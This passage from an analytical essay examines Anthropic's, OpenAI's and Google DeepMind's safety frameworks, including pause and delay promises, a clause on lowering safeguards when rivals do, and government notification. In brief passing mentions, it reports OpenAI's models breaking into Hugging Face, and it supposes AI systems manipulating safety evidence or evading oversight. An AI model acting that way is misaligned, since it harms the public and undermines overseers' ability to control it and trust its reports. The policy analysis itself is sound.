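It could also mean that the promise did not depend on competitors. The 2023 text again supports him on that reading, since Anthropic rejected the risk from rivals as an excuse and allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, described the policy as one the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable aspect. Karnofsky writes that the policy always had language saying that Anthropic might revise away key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar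 ones. That describes the footnote added in October 2024 fairly but the first version generously. Williams and Freund likewise call the original exception narrow and say that the second version broadened it.

Finally, the text never made the promise binding in the sense that Anthropic could not take it back. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it could and probably would amend its testing and pause procedure over time, and its board had the power to do so without any outsider's agreement.

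An employee who said in 2023 that Anthropic had committed to pause alone was describing the policy accurately, but it was wrong to say that Anthropic could not change its mind. After October 2024, the claim that Anthropic would pause alone also needed a qualification about rivals. This was easy to miss because Anthropic put it in a footnote, while the opening summary still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Critics who read the whole document could have seen the weakness, and some did, but that does not excuse the company, which benefited from the stronger impression and did little to correct it.

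Karnofsky disputes that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes, because version 3.0 took a year from when he began pushing for it in February 2025. Later changes came faster, as Anthropic issued versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 between 2 April and 26 May 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Smaller revisions take less time, but the pace suggests that procedure alone will not stop a developer from changing a promise.

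### Does it help if one developer pauses?

Anthropic's decision rests on the claim that pausing alone could do more harm than good. An example with made-up numbers shows when that would be true. Suppose there are three developers whose risks of causing a catastrophe are independent. In a given year, the most careful developer has a 2 percent chance of causing one, and the other two have a 4 percent chance each. The most careful developer then pauses, which reduces its own risk to zero.

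| What happens | Risk from each of the other two | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 4% | 9.7% |
| The careful developer pauses and nothing else changes | 4% | 7.8% |
| It pauses and its business moves to the others | 5% | 9.75% |
| It pauses and the others become more careful | 3% | 5.9% |

In the third case, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 percent, so the pause no longer has any benefit. The break-even point is just under 5 percent, so the pause backfires only if it makes each of the other developers about a quarter more dangerous.

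That could happen if customers and investors moved to the other companies, giving them more money for training. Talented staff might follow. The other companies might also lose access to safety research the careful developer would have done, or feel less pressure to match its standards. Karnofsky believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, but he does not name them.

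How much business Anthropic would lose to competitors during a pause would depend on how long the pause lasted. Under the 2023 policy, customers would have kept the models they already had, so a pause of a few months might have cost Anthropic little. Karnofsky thought the higher safety levels might require a pause of several years, which would cost it more because the old models would by then be far behind.

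The result also depends on which developer pauses. If one of the 4 percent developers stopped instead and nothing else changed, the total would fall to about 5.9 percent, the same as if the careful developer's pause had led both rivals to improve. A promise to pause is therefore most useful from less careful companies, which are also the least likely to make one.

The main argument for one company pausing alone is that it could influence others. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. Companies often warn about AI while continuing to build it, so giving up revenue would be more convincing than another warning. Karnofsky replies that a company can lose influence by dropping out. Others may take a call for a general slowdown more seriously from a company that is winning,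 just as an offer of a draw is more credible from the chess player in the better position.

Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a wider pause, but not because of the old policy. He argues that stopping for that reason would make Anthropic look as though it had taken itself out of the race with a careless promise and now wanted to hold everyone else back. Mowshowitz, crediting Drake Thomas, also finds some force in the moral argument that a decent actor does not impose a serious risk of extinction on other people, even if someone else would do so anyway. Someone who accepts this argument might want Anthropic to pause even in the third case.

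For everyone else, the question is mostly empirical. If a pause moves business to other developers, they should gain customers, staff and funding unusually quickly afterward, and should also release models sooner or test them less. Changes in releases and testing matter more, since a company can grow without becoming more dangerous. Evidence that the pause set an example would be other developers delaying releases or adopting stronger safeguards, ideally citing the pause, or governments beginning to require such measures. If neither pattern appears, and release dates and safeguards follow their earlier trend, the simple 7.8 percent case is the best guess. None of this measures the risk of catastrophe directly, and companies change their release dates for many reasons, so a single pause is unlikely to settle the question.

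There was little evidence of this kind when Anthropic made its decision. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, which suggests that companies copy each other. But publishing a framework is much easier than stopping work, and rivals may be much less willing to copy a pause. Companies may also copy weaker promises. Other leading companies have also retreated from their pledges to pause, though Anthropic's example may not have been the cause.

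## Anthropic's commitments that depend on its competitors

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause and added narrower promises to delay that depend on what its competitors do. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new promises are in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December.

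### The three scenarios

In two of the three scenarios in Appendix A, Anthropic promises to delay both development and release, but only for models it calls "highly capable". The term roughly means AI that doubles the speed of AI progress.

| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises | When the promise ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear lead:** Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and no competitor will soon have one | "Clear evidence" about competitors | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic can make the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
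| **Careful competitors:** every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | "Strong evidence" about all of them | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs | Anthropic matches them, by its own best estimate |
| **One better safeguard:** a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" about that safeguard | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Anthropic matches it |

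Under the clear-lead promise, Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence, but it can resume as soon as it stops believing that its lead is significant. If it were eight months ahead, for example, it could spend most of that time on safety and then carry on even if it had not contained the risk. The time spent on safety would still be valuable, since eight months is a long time in AI research.

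To resume while still ahead of its competitors, Anthropic would have to argue that even malicious insiders, including its chief executive, could not use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model was unlikely to cause one on its own. Anthropic adds that by then AI systems may be doing much of the research behind such arguments, and could manipulate the evidence.

In the careful-competitors scenario, a single careless company releases Anthropic from its promise if that company has a highly capable model or soon will. Because the condition covers all such competitors, the evidence is also hard to gather. If there were four of them and Anthropic were 90 percent sure that each was careful, it would be only about 66 percent sure that all four were (0.9⁴, assuming independence). To be 90 percent sure of all four, it would need to be more than 97 percent sure of each.

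The promise about a single better safeguard is the only one that doesn't require a highly capable model, so it can apply today. If a competitor found a cheap filter that blocked many more requests for help with weapons, Anthropic would have to try to match it but could keep releasing models in the meantime. Williams and Freund think this promise supports a "race to the top" and want other companies to copy it.

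"Race to the Top" is also Anthropic's name for its strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how it works in recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and this makes those companies more interested in the practice. He thinks the strategy works best for the leading company, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep a lead that Appendix A might require it to give up. He also says Anthropic has given up substantial parts of its commercial lead before.

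### A careless competitor close behind

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model that it cannot show is safe, and a competitor with poor safeguards is three months behind. Appendix A does not require Anthropic to delay, because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and not all of its competitors are careful. It would require a delay if the competitor fell far behind, or if the competitor became careful and overtook Anthropic on safety.

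The same is true if the competitor is merely secretive, because Anthropic would lack strong evidence that the competitor was careful. So the promises to delay cover situations where delay is least risky for Anthropic, and leave out close races, where companies have the most reason to neglect safety.

This gap follows from Anthropic's reasons for dropping the old promise, but it leaves the company free to go ahead even when a pause would reduce total risk.

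Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve its risk reports. If its decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report too. If Anthropic also considers the industry-wide risk high, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain the benefits of continuing.

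These approvals could stop a bad decision, but the Trust may have less power than it seems. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

A second gap concerns weapons. A model could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon and still not count as "highly capable", because that term covers only the automation of AI research. For a weapons-capable model, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing protections, but it does not promise a delay if they are inadequate.

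Anthropic can always choose to pause. In April 2026, it added a statement to version 3.1 of its policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that Appendix A does not cover. Anthropic said the addition only clarified a freedom it had always had. The statement helps rebut anyone inside the company who argues that the policy permits a pause only in the listed scenarios. However, it doesn't specify what would trigger a pause, and Anthropic could satisfy it by seriously considering a pause and deciding against one.

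Amodei goes a little further in his essay. He considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise does not depend on competitors, but it would apply only in an extreme case. A company that doubts its next model is safe may still believe that safe AI is possible, and the promise would not then require it to stop.

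### The automated research threshold

Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and development. One of the two ways to meet the threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

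- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. A company progressing at double speed would therefore have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

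Anthropic has revised this test twice since February. The original wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could have meant doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the pace of progress, which is probably harder to double because research also depends on computing power and twice as much work does not always produce twice as much progress.

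Anthropic changed the baseline in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company compared the current pace with its estimate of the pace without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires the current pace to be double the fastest sustained pace the company has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

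Suppose, for illustration, that AI capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale. The easy discoveries are now gone, so capabilities would improve by only 5 points a year without AI's help, but with it they still improve by 10. That is double the rate expected without AI, so it could have met the old test for the rate of progress, but it fails the new test because it is no faster than the historical rate.

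Anthropic's reason for the change is sensible. It wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, when AI systems do much of the work of building better ones and progress speeds up. AI that only offsets a slowdown in progress may never lead to that. But both revisions made the threshold harder to meet, so the promises to delay are less likely to apply. Anthropic also concedes that it has been difficult to turn the threshold into a workable test.

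### What Anthropic announced in November 2026

In documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant passage. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

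On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not on anything it had seen in its current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

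There is a good case for letting forecasts count, because a company that waited for test results would always be late. By the time a new model's results show that progress has sped up, the research behind that model is already finished. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

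Anthropic had already begun some of its own plans for this threshold. It had launched its ambitious security research projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and that it had compared this system with the efforts of outside bug bounty participants.

If Anthropic's public report on a highly capable model omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, an independent reviewer must see a fuller version and publish an assessment. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewer.

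### Whether either promise to delay applied

In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. On the public evidence, neither promise to delay applied.

Anthropic's clear-lead promise applies only if the company has a highly capable model or is about to develop one. Its announcement suggests that it expected to develop one but gives no date, so it is unclear whether the model was imminent. "Highly capable" also describes a single model, while dramatic acceleration is a trend across several, so Anthropic could argue that it had met the acceleration threshold without yet having a highly capable model.

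Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. Such evidence would be very hard to find, because OpenAI's public models were about as good as Anthropic's and Altman expected OpenAI to have AGI internally by the end of the year. He may have been too optimistic, but Anthropic would need strong reasons to dismiss his forecast.

Anthropic's policy depends on whether a competitor will soon have AI that doubles the pace of progress. Two companies with similar scores on benchmarks, or on an index that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, may not be equally close to that threshold. A competitor with equally good public models might get much less research out of them, or it might have a far stronger model that it has not released. Similar scores matter here mainly because they make it hard for Anthropic to show a clear lead.

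Anthropic's careful-competitors promise would apply only if there were strong evidence that OpenAI, and any other company close to a highly capable model, could contain catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July makes such evidence harder to find, even if OpenAI had fixed the problem by November.

Anthropic was therefore probably in a situation that neither promise covered, with at least one close competitor whose safety it could not vouch for. It chose to delay some work in 2026, although neither promise appears to have required the delay.

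### Promises that are easier to keep

The best defence of Appendix A is that Anthropic could keep the promises in it. A company with a clear lead can slow down without falling behind, and a company whose competitors are all careful should not lose much by matching them. The 2023 promise could have required a long pause during a close race, when Anthropic would have been most tempted to break it.

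The November announcement offers some support for this view. Anthropic declared that a high threshold had been met without waiting for proof from its current models, and it may have found this easier because the declaration no longer forced it to pause. But companies selling shares to the public also have legal reasons to disclose important risks, so the new policy may not be the only reason for the announcement.

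However, Anthropic might lose a lot by keeping even the clear-lead promise. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors if that plan fails. If so, Anthropic would have to delay just after its plan had succeeded and before any competitor's had. It would give up much less than its survival, but investors might still object strongly.

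### Triggers that may never be provable

A more serious objection is that Anthropic may never have the evidence that would oblige it to delay. To establish a clear lead, it must show that no other company, including any that works in secret, is about to catch up. It must also know how well its competitors guard against theft, insiders and their own models before it can establish that they are careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information and will have to use its "best judgment".

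Companies have recently begun to share some of the relevant data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) charts Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, in response to a similar chart from OpenAI. The two charts make the companies easier to compare, but pretraining loss leaves out the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how much they speed up research. Companies that have not published a chart cannot be compared this way.

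METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research, on the grounds that this evidence could help competitors. That concern is reasonable, but other companies can make the same argument. If they all withhold such evidence, none of them can show the others how close they are to the threshold.

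Anthropic hopes companies will invest in showing each other that they are careful, and says it intends to do so itself. Its promise gives competitors a reason to make that investment, because a competitor that proved it was careful could oblige Anthropic to keep up. But the promise is better at preserving high standards than at creating them, because if two companies both adopted it and neither was careful, neither would have to improve first.

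Anthropic could reduce the problem by reversing the burden of proof. At present it may go ahead unless it has strong evidence that its competitors are far behind or careful. It could instead promise to delay unless it had strong evidence that a careless competitor was close. Anthropic would then delay when it was uncertain, which would make the promise much stronger but also more demanding. As a less demanding change, Anthropic could publish which scenario it believes it is in, and why, whenever it declares a model highly capable. Appendix A does not currently require this.

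## OpenAI's clause on lowering safeguards when a rival does

In its promises to delay, Anthropic says little about what it will do if a close competitor is careless. OpenAI added a clause for that case in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, provided it meets four conditions.

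### What OpenAI normally requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of AI ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability makes an existing danger considerably worse, for example by helping someone with basic scientific training to make a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a new pathogen that could kill millions.

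OpenAI promises not to release a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient.

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures the High threshold against the tools available in 2021, so a model that meets it counts as High even if a competitor has since released something just as dangerous. A competitor's actions can change only how much protection OpenAI thinks the model needs.

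### The four conditions

Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's announcement of the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only release. Release is the more sensible trigger, because attackers can't use a competitor's unreleased model unless they steal it.

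This condition is easiest to meet when the competitor publishes its model's weights, because OpenAI can then download the model and test it. If the competitor offers the model only through its own website, OpenAI can check whether it answers dangerous questions, but not how closely the competitor monitors its users or guards the weights. A lack of evaluations doesn't meet the condition either, because it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a model is safe but doesn't confirm that it is dangerous. For example, the think tank CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how DeepSeek and Alibaba, within weeks of another open-weight release, released models of similar capability without comparable evaluations.

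OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. It doesn't have to name the competitor, describe which safeguards it is lowering, or announce the change before it takes effect. Even so, this is probably the most useful condition, because a company that has to admit to lowering its standards will think harder about doing it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz welcomes the condition but wants OpenAI also to name the other company and explain what that company is doing wrong.

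Next, OpenAI must assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It makes this assessment itself and gives no figure for a meaningful increase.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. The framework does not specify how much more protective, or who would receive the information. Some of this information might help attackers, so OpenAI could have a legitimate reason to keep it vague.

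The adjustment applies only to the ability in question, so a competitor's release of a model with weak biology safeguards would not allow OpenAI to relax its protections against cyberattacks. But the clause does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the competitor improves or withdraws its model. Anthropic's 2024 escape clause also lacked this requirement, though unlike OpenAI's it came with a promise to press for regulation.

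OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, but the chief executive appoints its members and can decide without it. The board can reverse the decision.

### A less visible way to take rivals into account

Apart from this clause, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

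This review looks like a bigger loophole than the clause that attracted the criticism. None of the four conditions applies to it. The group could decide that fairly weak safeguards are sufficient because similar models are already on the market, and OpenAI could maintain that it had not adjusted its requirements. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, including any context that was decisive, but it may summarise or redact what it publishes.

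### The case for looking at marginal risk

Both provisions rest on marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to the total. The argument is strongest when an equally capable model is already free to download. Nobody can recall that model, and anyone who wants help with a weapon can use it, so an attacker loses very little if OpenAI withholds its own model or adds strict filters.

Everyone else may lose more from the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published as the company prepared to release its GPT-6 Astra model, warned that the extra safety checks could sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems. Safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's internal monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors.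 It would be odd to accept these drawbacks forever to deny people something they can get elsewhere.

The argument is weaker if the other model is not equal to OpenAI's. OpenAI's model might be more capable, or easier to use than one an attacker has to install and run. Mowshowitz thinks the clause would be an easy excuse to lower safeguards in such cases, especially when the competitor is well behind.

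It also applies only to misuse. An attacker with one unguarded model may gain little from a second, but a model that acts against its developer's wishes does harm regardless of what other models are available. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the break-in would have been just as harmful if a competitor's models could have done the same. OpenAI's framework distinguishes between safeguards against malicious users and safeguards against a misaligned model, yet the clause allows OpenAI to lower either kind.

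### How negligible risks add up

Even for misuse, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent a year, and five developers each weaken their safeguards, adding 0.3 percentage points apiece. Each calls its own contribution negligible, but together they add 1.5 points, raising the chance to 3.5 percent.

The later developers would find it easier to justify their decisions than the earlier ones, because the same added risk is a smaller increase relative to the current level. The first developer adds 0.3 points to a risk of 2 percent, an increase of 15 percent. By the time the fifth decides, the risk is 3.2 percent, and adding 0.3 points increases it by only about 9 percent.

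An increase of 0.3 points isn't obviously negligible either. If the catastrophe would kill 5,000 people, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, each developer's decision would cause 15 deaths a year on average, and all five decisions together would cause 75.

Developers could avoid this by measuring increases from a fixed starting point and limiting the total. With a limit of 0.5 points, the first developer could go ahead but the second could not, because together they would add 0.6. Developers would have to agree on who may use the allowance, and the clause exists because they lack such agreements. But OpenAI could fix the starting point by itself, as it has already done by comparing the help its models give with weapons to the help that tools gave in 2021. It would then have to count other developers' earlier increases instead of treating them as background.

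### How two companies can both move down

OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It would prevent one between two companies that agreed on a single measure of safety, because the more careful company could lower its safeguards only to just above the other's, and the less careful company could not lower its safeguards at all.

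Real safeguards are harder to rank. Suppose companies A and B both filter dangerous answers and check users' identities, and each safeguard is scored out of 10. A believes filters matter more, while B believes identity checks do. Each company allows itself to reduce its safeguards as long as it stays ahead of the other on the one it considers more important.

| | A's filters | A's checks | B's filters | B's checks |
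|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Each cuts its better safeguard to just above the other's | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Each cuts its weaker safeguard by a point | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Each cuts its better safeguard again | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

At every stage, A has the better filters and B has the better checks, so each can sincerely claim to be the more protective company even as its combined score falls from 12 to 7. They could keep lowering their safeguards this way until almost none were left.

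Mowshowitz anticipated this problem, worrying that two laboratories could each call the other reckless. He suggests that OpenAI should lower its safeguards only if a trusted third party confirms that its model is no more capable than the competitor's and that its protections clearly include everything the competitor does and more. Under that rule, neither company in the example could have lowered its safeguards first, because each was initially weaker than the other on one safeguard.

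His rule would not limit OpenAI much if a single company were very careless. If OpenAI scored 80 out of 100 on an agreed scale and the careless company scored 20, OpenAI could drop to 21 and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

### The critics and OpenAI's answer

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported some of the first reactions for Fortune. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governed its decisions.

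Neither quotation addresses the four conditions. But Marcus is right that a promise with this clause is only as reliable as OpenAI's judgment of its competitors.

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause covers Critical systems, but OpenAI would still need better safeguards than the rival had. The clause mentions only the level of safeguards, so it is unclear whether a rival's release could override the promise to halt development.

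Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, took a different view in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He called the section on marginal risk good and thought it might make it easier for OpenAI to admit if its safeguards were ever inadequate. He did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, but preferred a public promise with supporting information to no promise. He thought the framework was too weak to constrain OpenAI much, with or without the clause.

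Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic criticism in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They classified the framework's provisions by how strongly each pushes OpenAI to act, from allowing an action to requiring it. They concluded that the framework allows the chief executive to release models with more dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers do so, and that it requires no risk evaluations. They based this partly on the framework being only a PDF file, an objection that would apply to any voluntary policy. Their point about the chief executive is more specific to OpenAI, and the framework's text supports it, except that the board has the power to step in.

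OpenAI does not appear to have answered these critics directly. Its closest reply is in the clause, where it writes that it would stay more protective than the other developer "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". That answers Tegmark only if people can check whether OpenAI is more protective, so the vague promise to share information matters a lot.

### Whether OpenAI has used the clause

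There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever used this clause. Because the clause requires a public acknowledgement, either OpenAI has not lowered its safeguards in this way or it has broken one of its own conditions. It is harder to rule out that OpenAI has used the review of baseline risk, since that review could influence a release without any announcement.

GPT-6 Astra has been the most likely occasion so far for OpenAI to use the clause. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI later confirmed that it had, making Astra its first model to do so. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with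 cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, justifies the release by these stronger protections and does not appeal to weaker ones elsewhere. This counts only slightly in OpenAI's favour, because it may not have known of any careless competitor with a comparable model, and without one it had no grounds for using the clause.

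The episode did expose a different weakness. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it needed a broader approach, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

### The 2026 governance framework

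By then OpenAI had a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It has no clause about competitors. If the risk that remains after safeguards is above acceptable levels, OpenAI will not release the model until it has reduced that risk. The document also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

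OpenAI's new governance framework did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The adjustment clause therefore remains in effect, but it may now be less useful to OpenAI. California can fine the company for violating the governance framework, which OpenAI files under state law and which makes no exception for cases where a rival is careless. On the most natural reading, OpenAI could use the clause to drop some of its extra precautions, but not to release a model whose risks are unacceptable under the governance framework.

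OpenAI still decides what is acceptable. It lists market analyses and insights from other deployed models among the evidence it may use to assess risk, so competitors could influence that decision too. If OpenAI made the governance framework itself more permissive, it would have to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. This duty is stronger than the one in the Preparedness Framework, which only requires OpenAI to acknowledge an adjustment, but the public might still find out only after the change.

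OpenAI does not appear to have finished rewriting the Preparedness Framework by early December. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to present structured evidence of safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and described a framework to codify this as still in progress. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have to show that its own training was safe, and a competitor's carelessness would not help it do so. OpenAI has not announced whether the new version will include the adjustment clause.

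## Google DeepMind's clause on informing governments

In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a clause about informing governments to its Frontier Safety Framework. If one of its models reaches a critical threshold and "poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company aims to share information with "appropriate government authorities". Governments could in principle make every developer act, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses concern how those companies would treat their own models if a rival were careless.

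Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced the clause, describes security against theft as a collective action problem. A government could solve that problem by imposing the same rules on everyone, but only if it knew about the danger and was willing to act.

### How the framework works

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, published on 17 April. Rijo (2026) found in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that it was still the newest in late September.

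Google's framework centres on five Critical Capability Levels, each the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. Three concern misuse: helping people with modest resources use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with high-impact cyberattacks, and manipulating people's beliefs and behaviour. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches the first if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

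Google tests each new frontier model before its first general release. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, Google must produce a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Version 3.1 also introduced two Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers a model so good at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that Google cannot rule out it significantly undermining human control.

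The clause on informing governments applies late in this process. Google does not say it aims to tell a government when a model sets off an alert or reaches a tracked level.

### What the clause leaves open

"Aim to" describes an intention, so Google could decide not to tell anyone and still say that it had aimed to. The weak wording matters more now that California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, because it is hard to prove that a company violated an aim.

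The clause does not specify which government authority Google DeepMind would inform. The company has its headquarters in London, its parent company is in California, and its models are sold worldwide. The British government, the US Commerce Department and the European Commission could all be appropriate, and they might respond very differently.

There is no deadline either. Google could report a danger the same day or after months of further testing.

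The information "may include" the model's characteristics, its test results and Google's plans for safeguards, subject to confidentiality and to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". Some secrecy is reasonable, since detailed results from testing a model's weapons-related capabilities could help an attacker. But the wording also lets Google withhold facts because they are commercially valuable.

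Google does not define "unmitigated," and the word is ambiguous. It makes more sense to read it as referring to the risk that remains after safeguards. Google applies some safeguards to all its models, so the clause would almost never apply if any safeguard counted as mitigation.

The clause's oddest qualifier limits sharing to cases "where it will facilitate safety of frontier AI". If Google expected a government to ignore a warning, it could conclude that giving one would not help. The clause might then not apply when a developer most needs a plan for government inaction. Google would have a better reason to withhold information if it expected a government to use it to build the same dangerous capability, but that expectation would also be a guess.

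The clause also does not require Google to stop work on the model. Under the framework, Google needs adequate safeguards against misuse before it releases a model to outsiders, but it needs only adequate security for the model's weights to develop the model further. Google could therefore tell a government that a model posed an unmitigated risk to the public and continue training it.

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher considers the new version a meaningful improvement but finds that it still relies on Google's own judgment, with little outside accountability. Google does not specify who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree. In version 2.0, it had at least named the internal councils that might review its response to an alert, including an AGI Safety Council.

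Some vagueness is defensible because government bodies change their names and responsibilities, and a company may need to use a classified channel. But Anthropic made a firmer commitment in 2024, when it promised to notify the US government whenever a model needed more than its ASL-2 safeguards, whether or not Anthropic thought the notice would be useful.

### How the framework changed

The clause has barely changed since Google DeepMind (2025) published version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*. The rest of the framework has changed more, beginning with version 3.0 (Google, 2025) in September 2025.

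| | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
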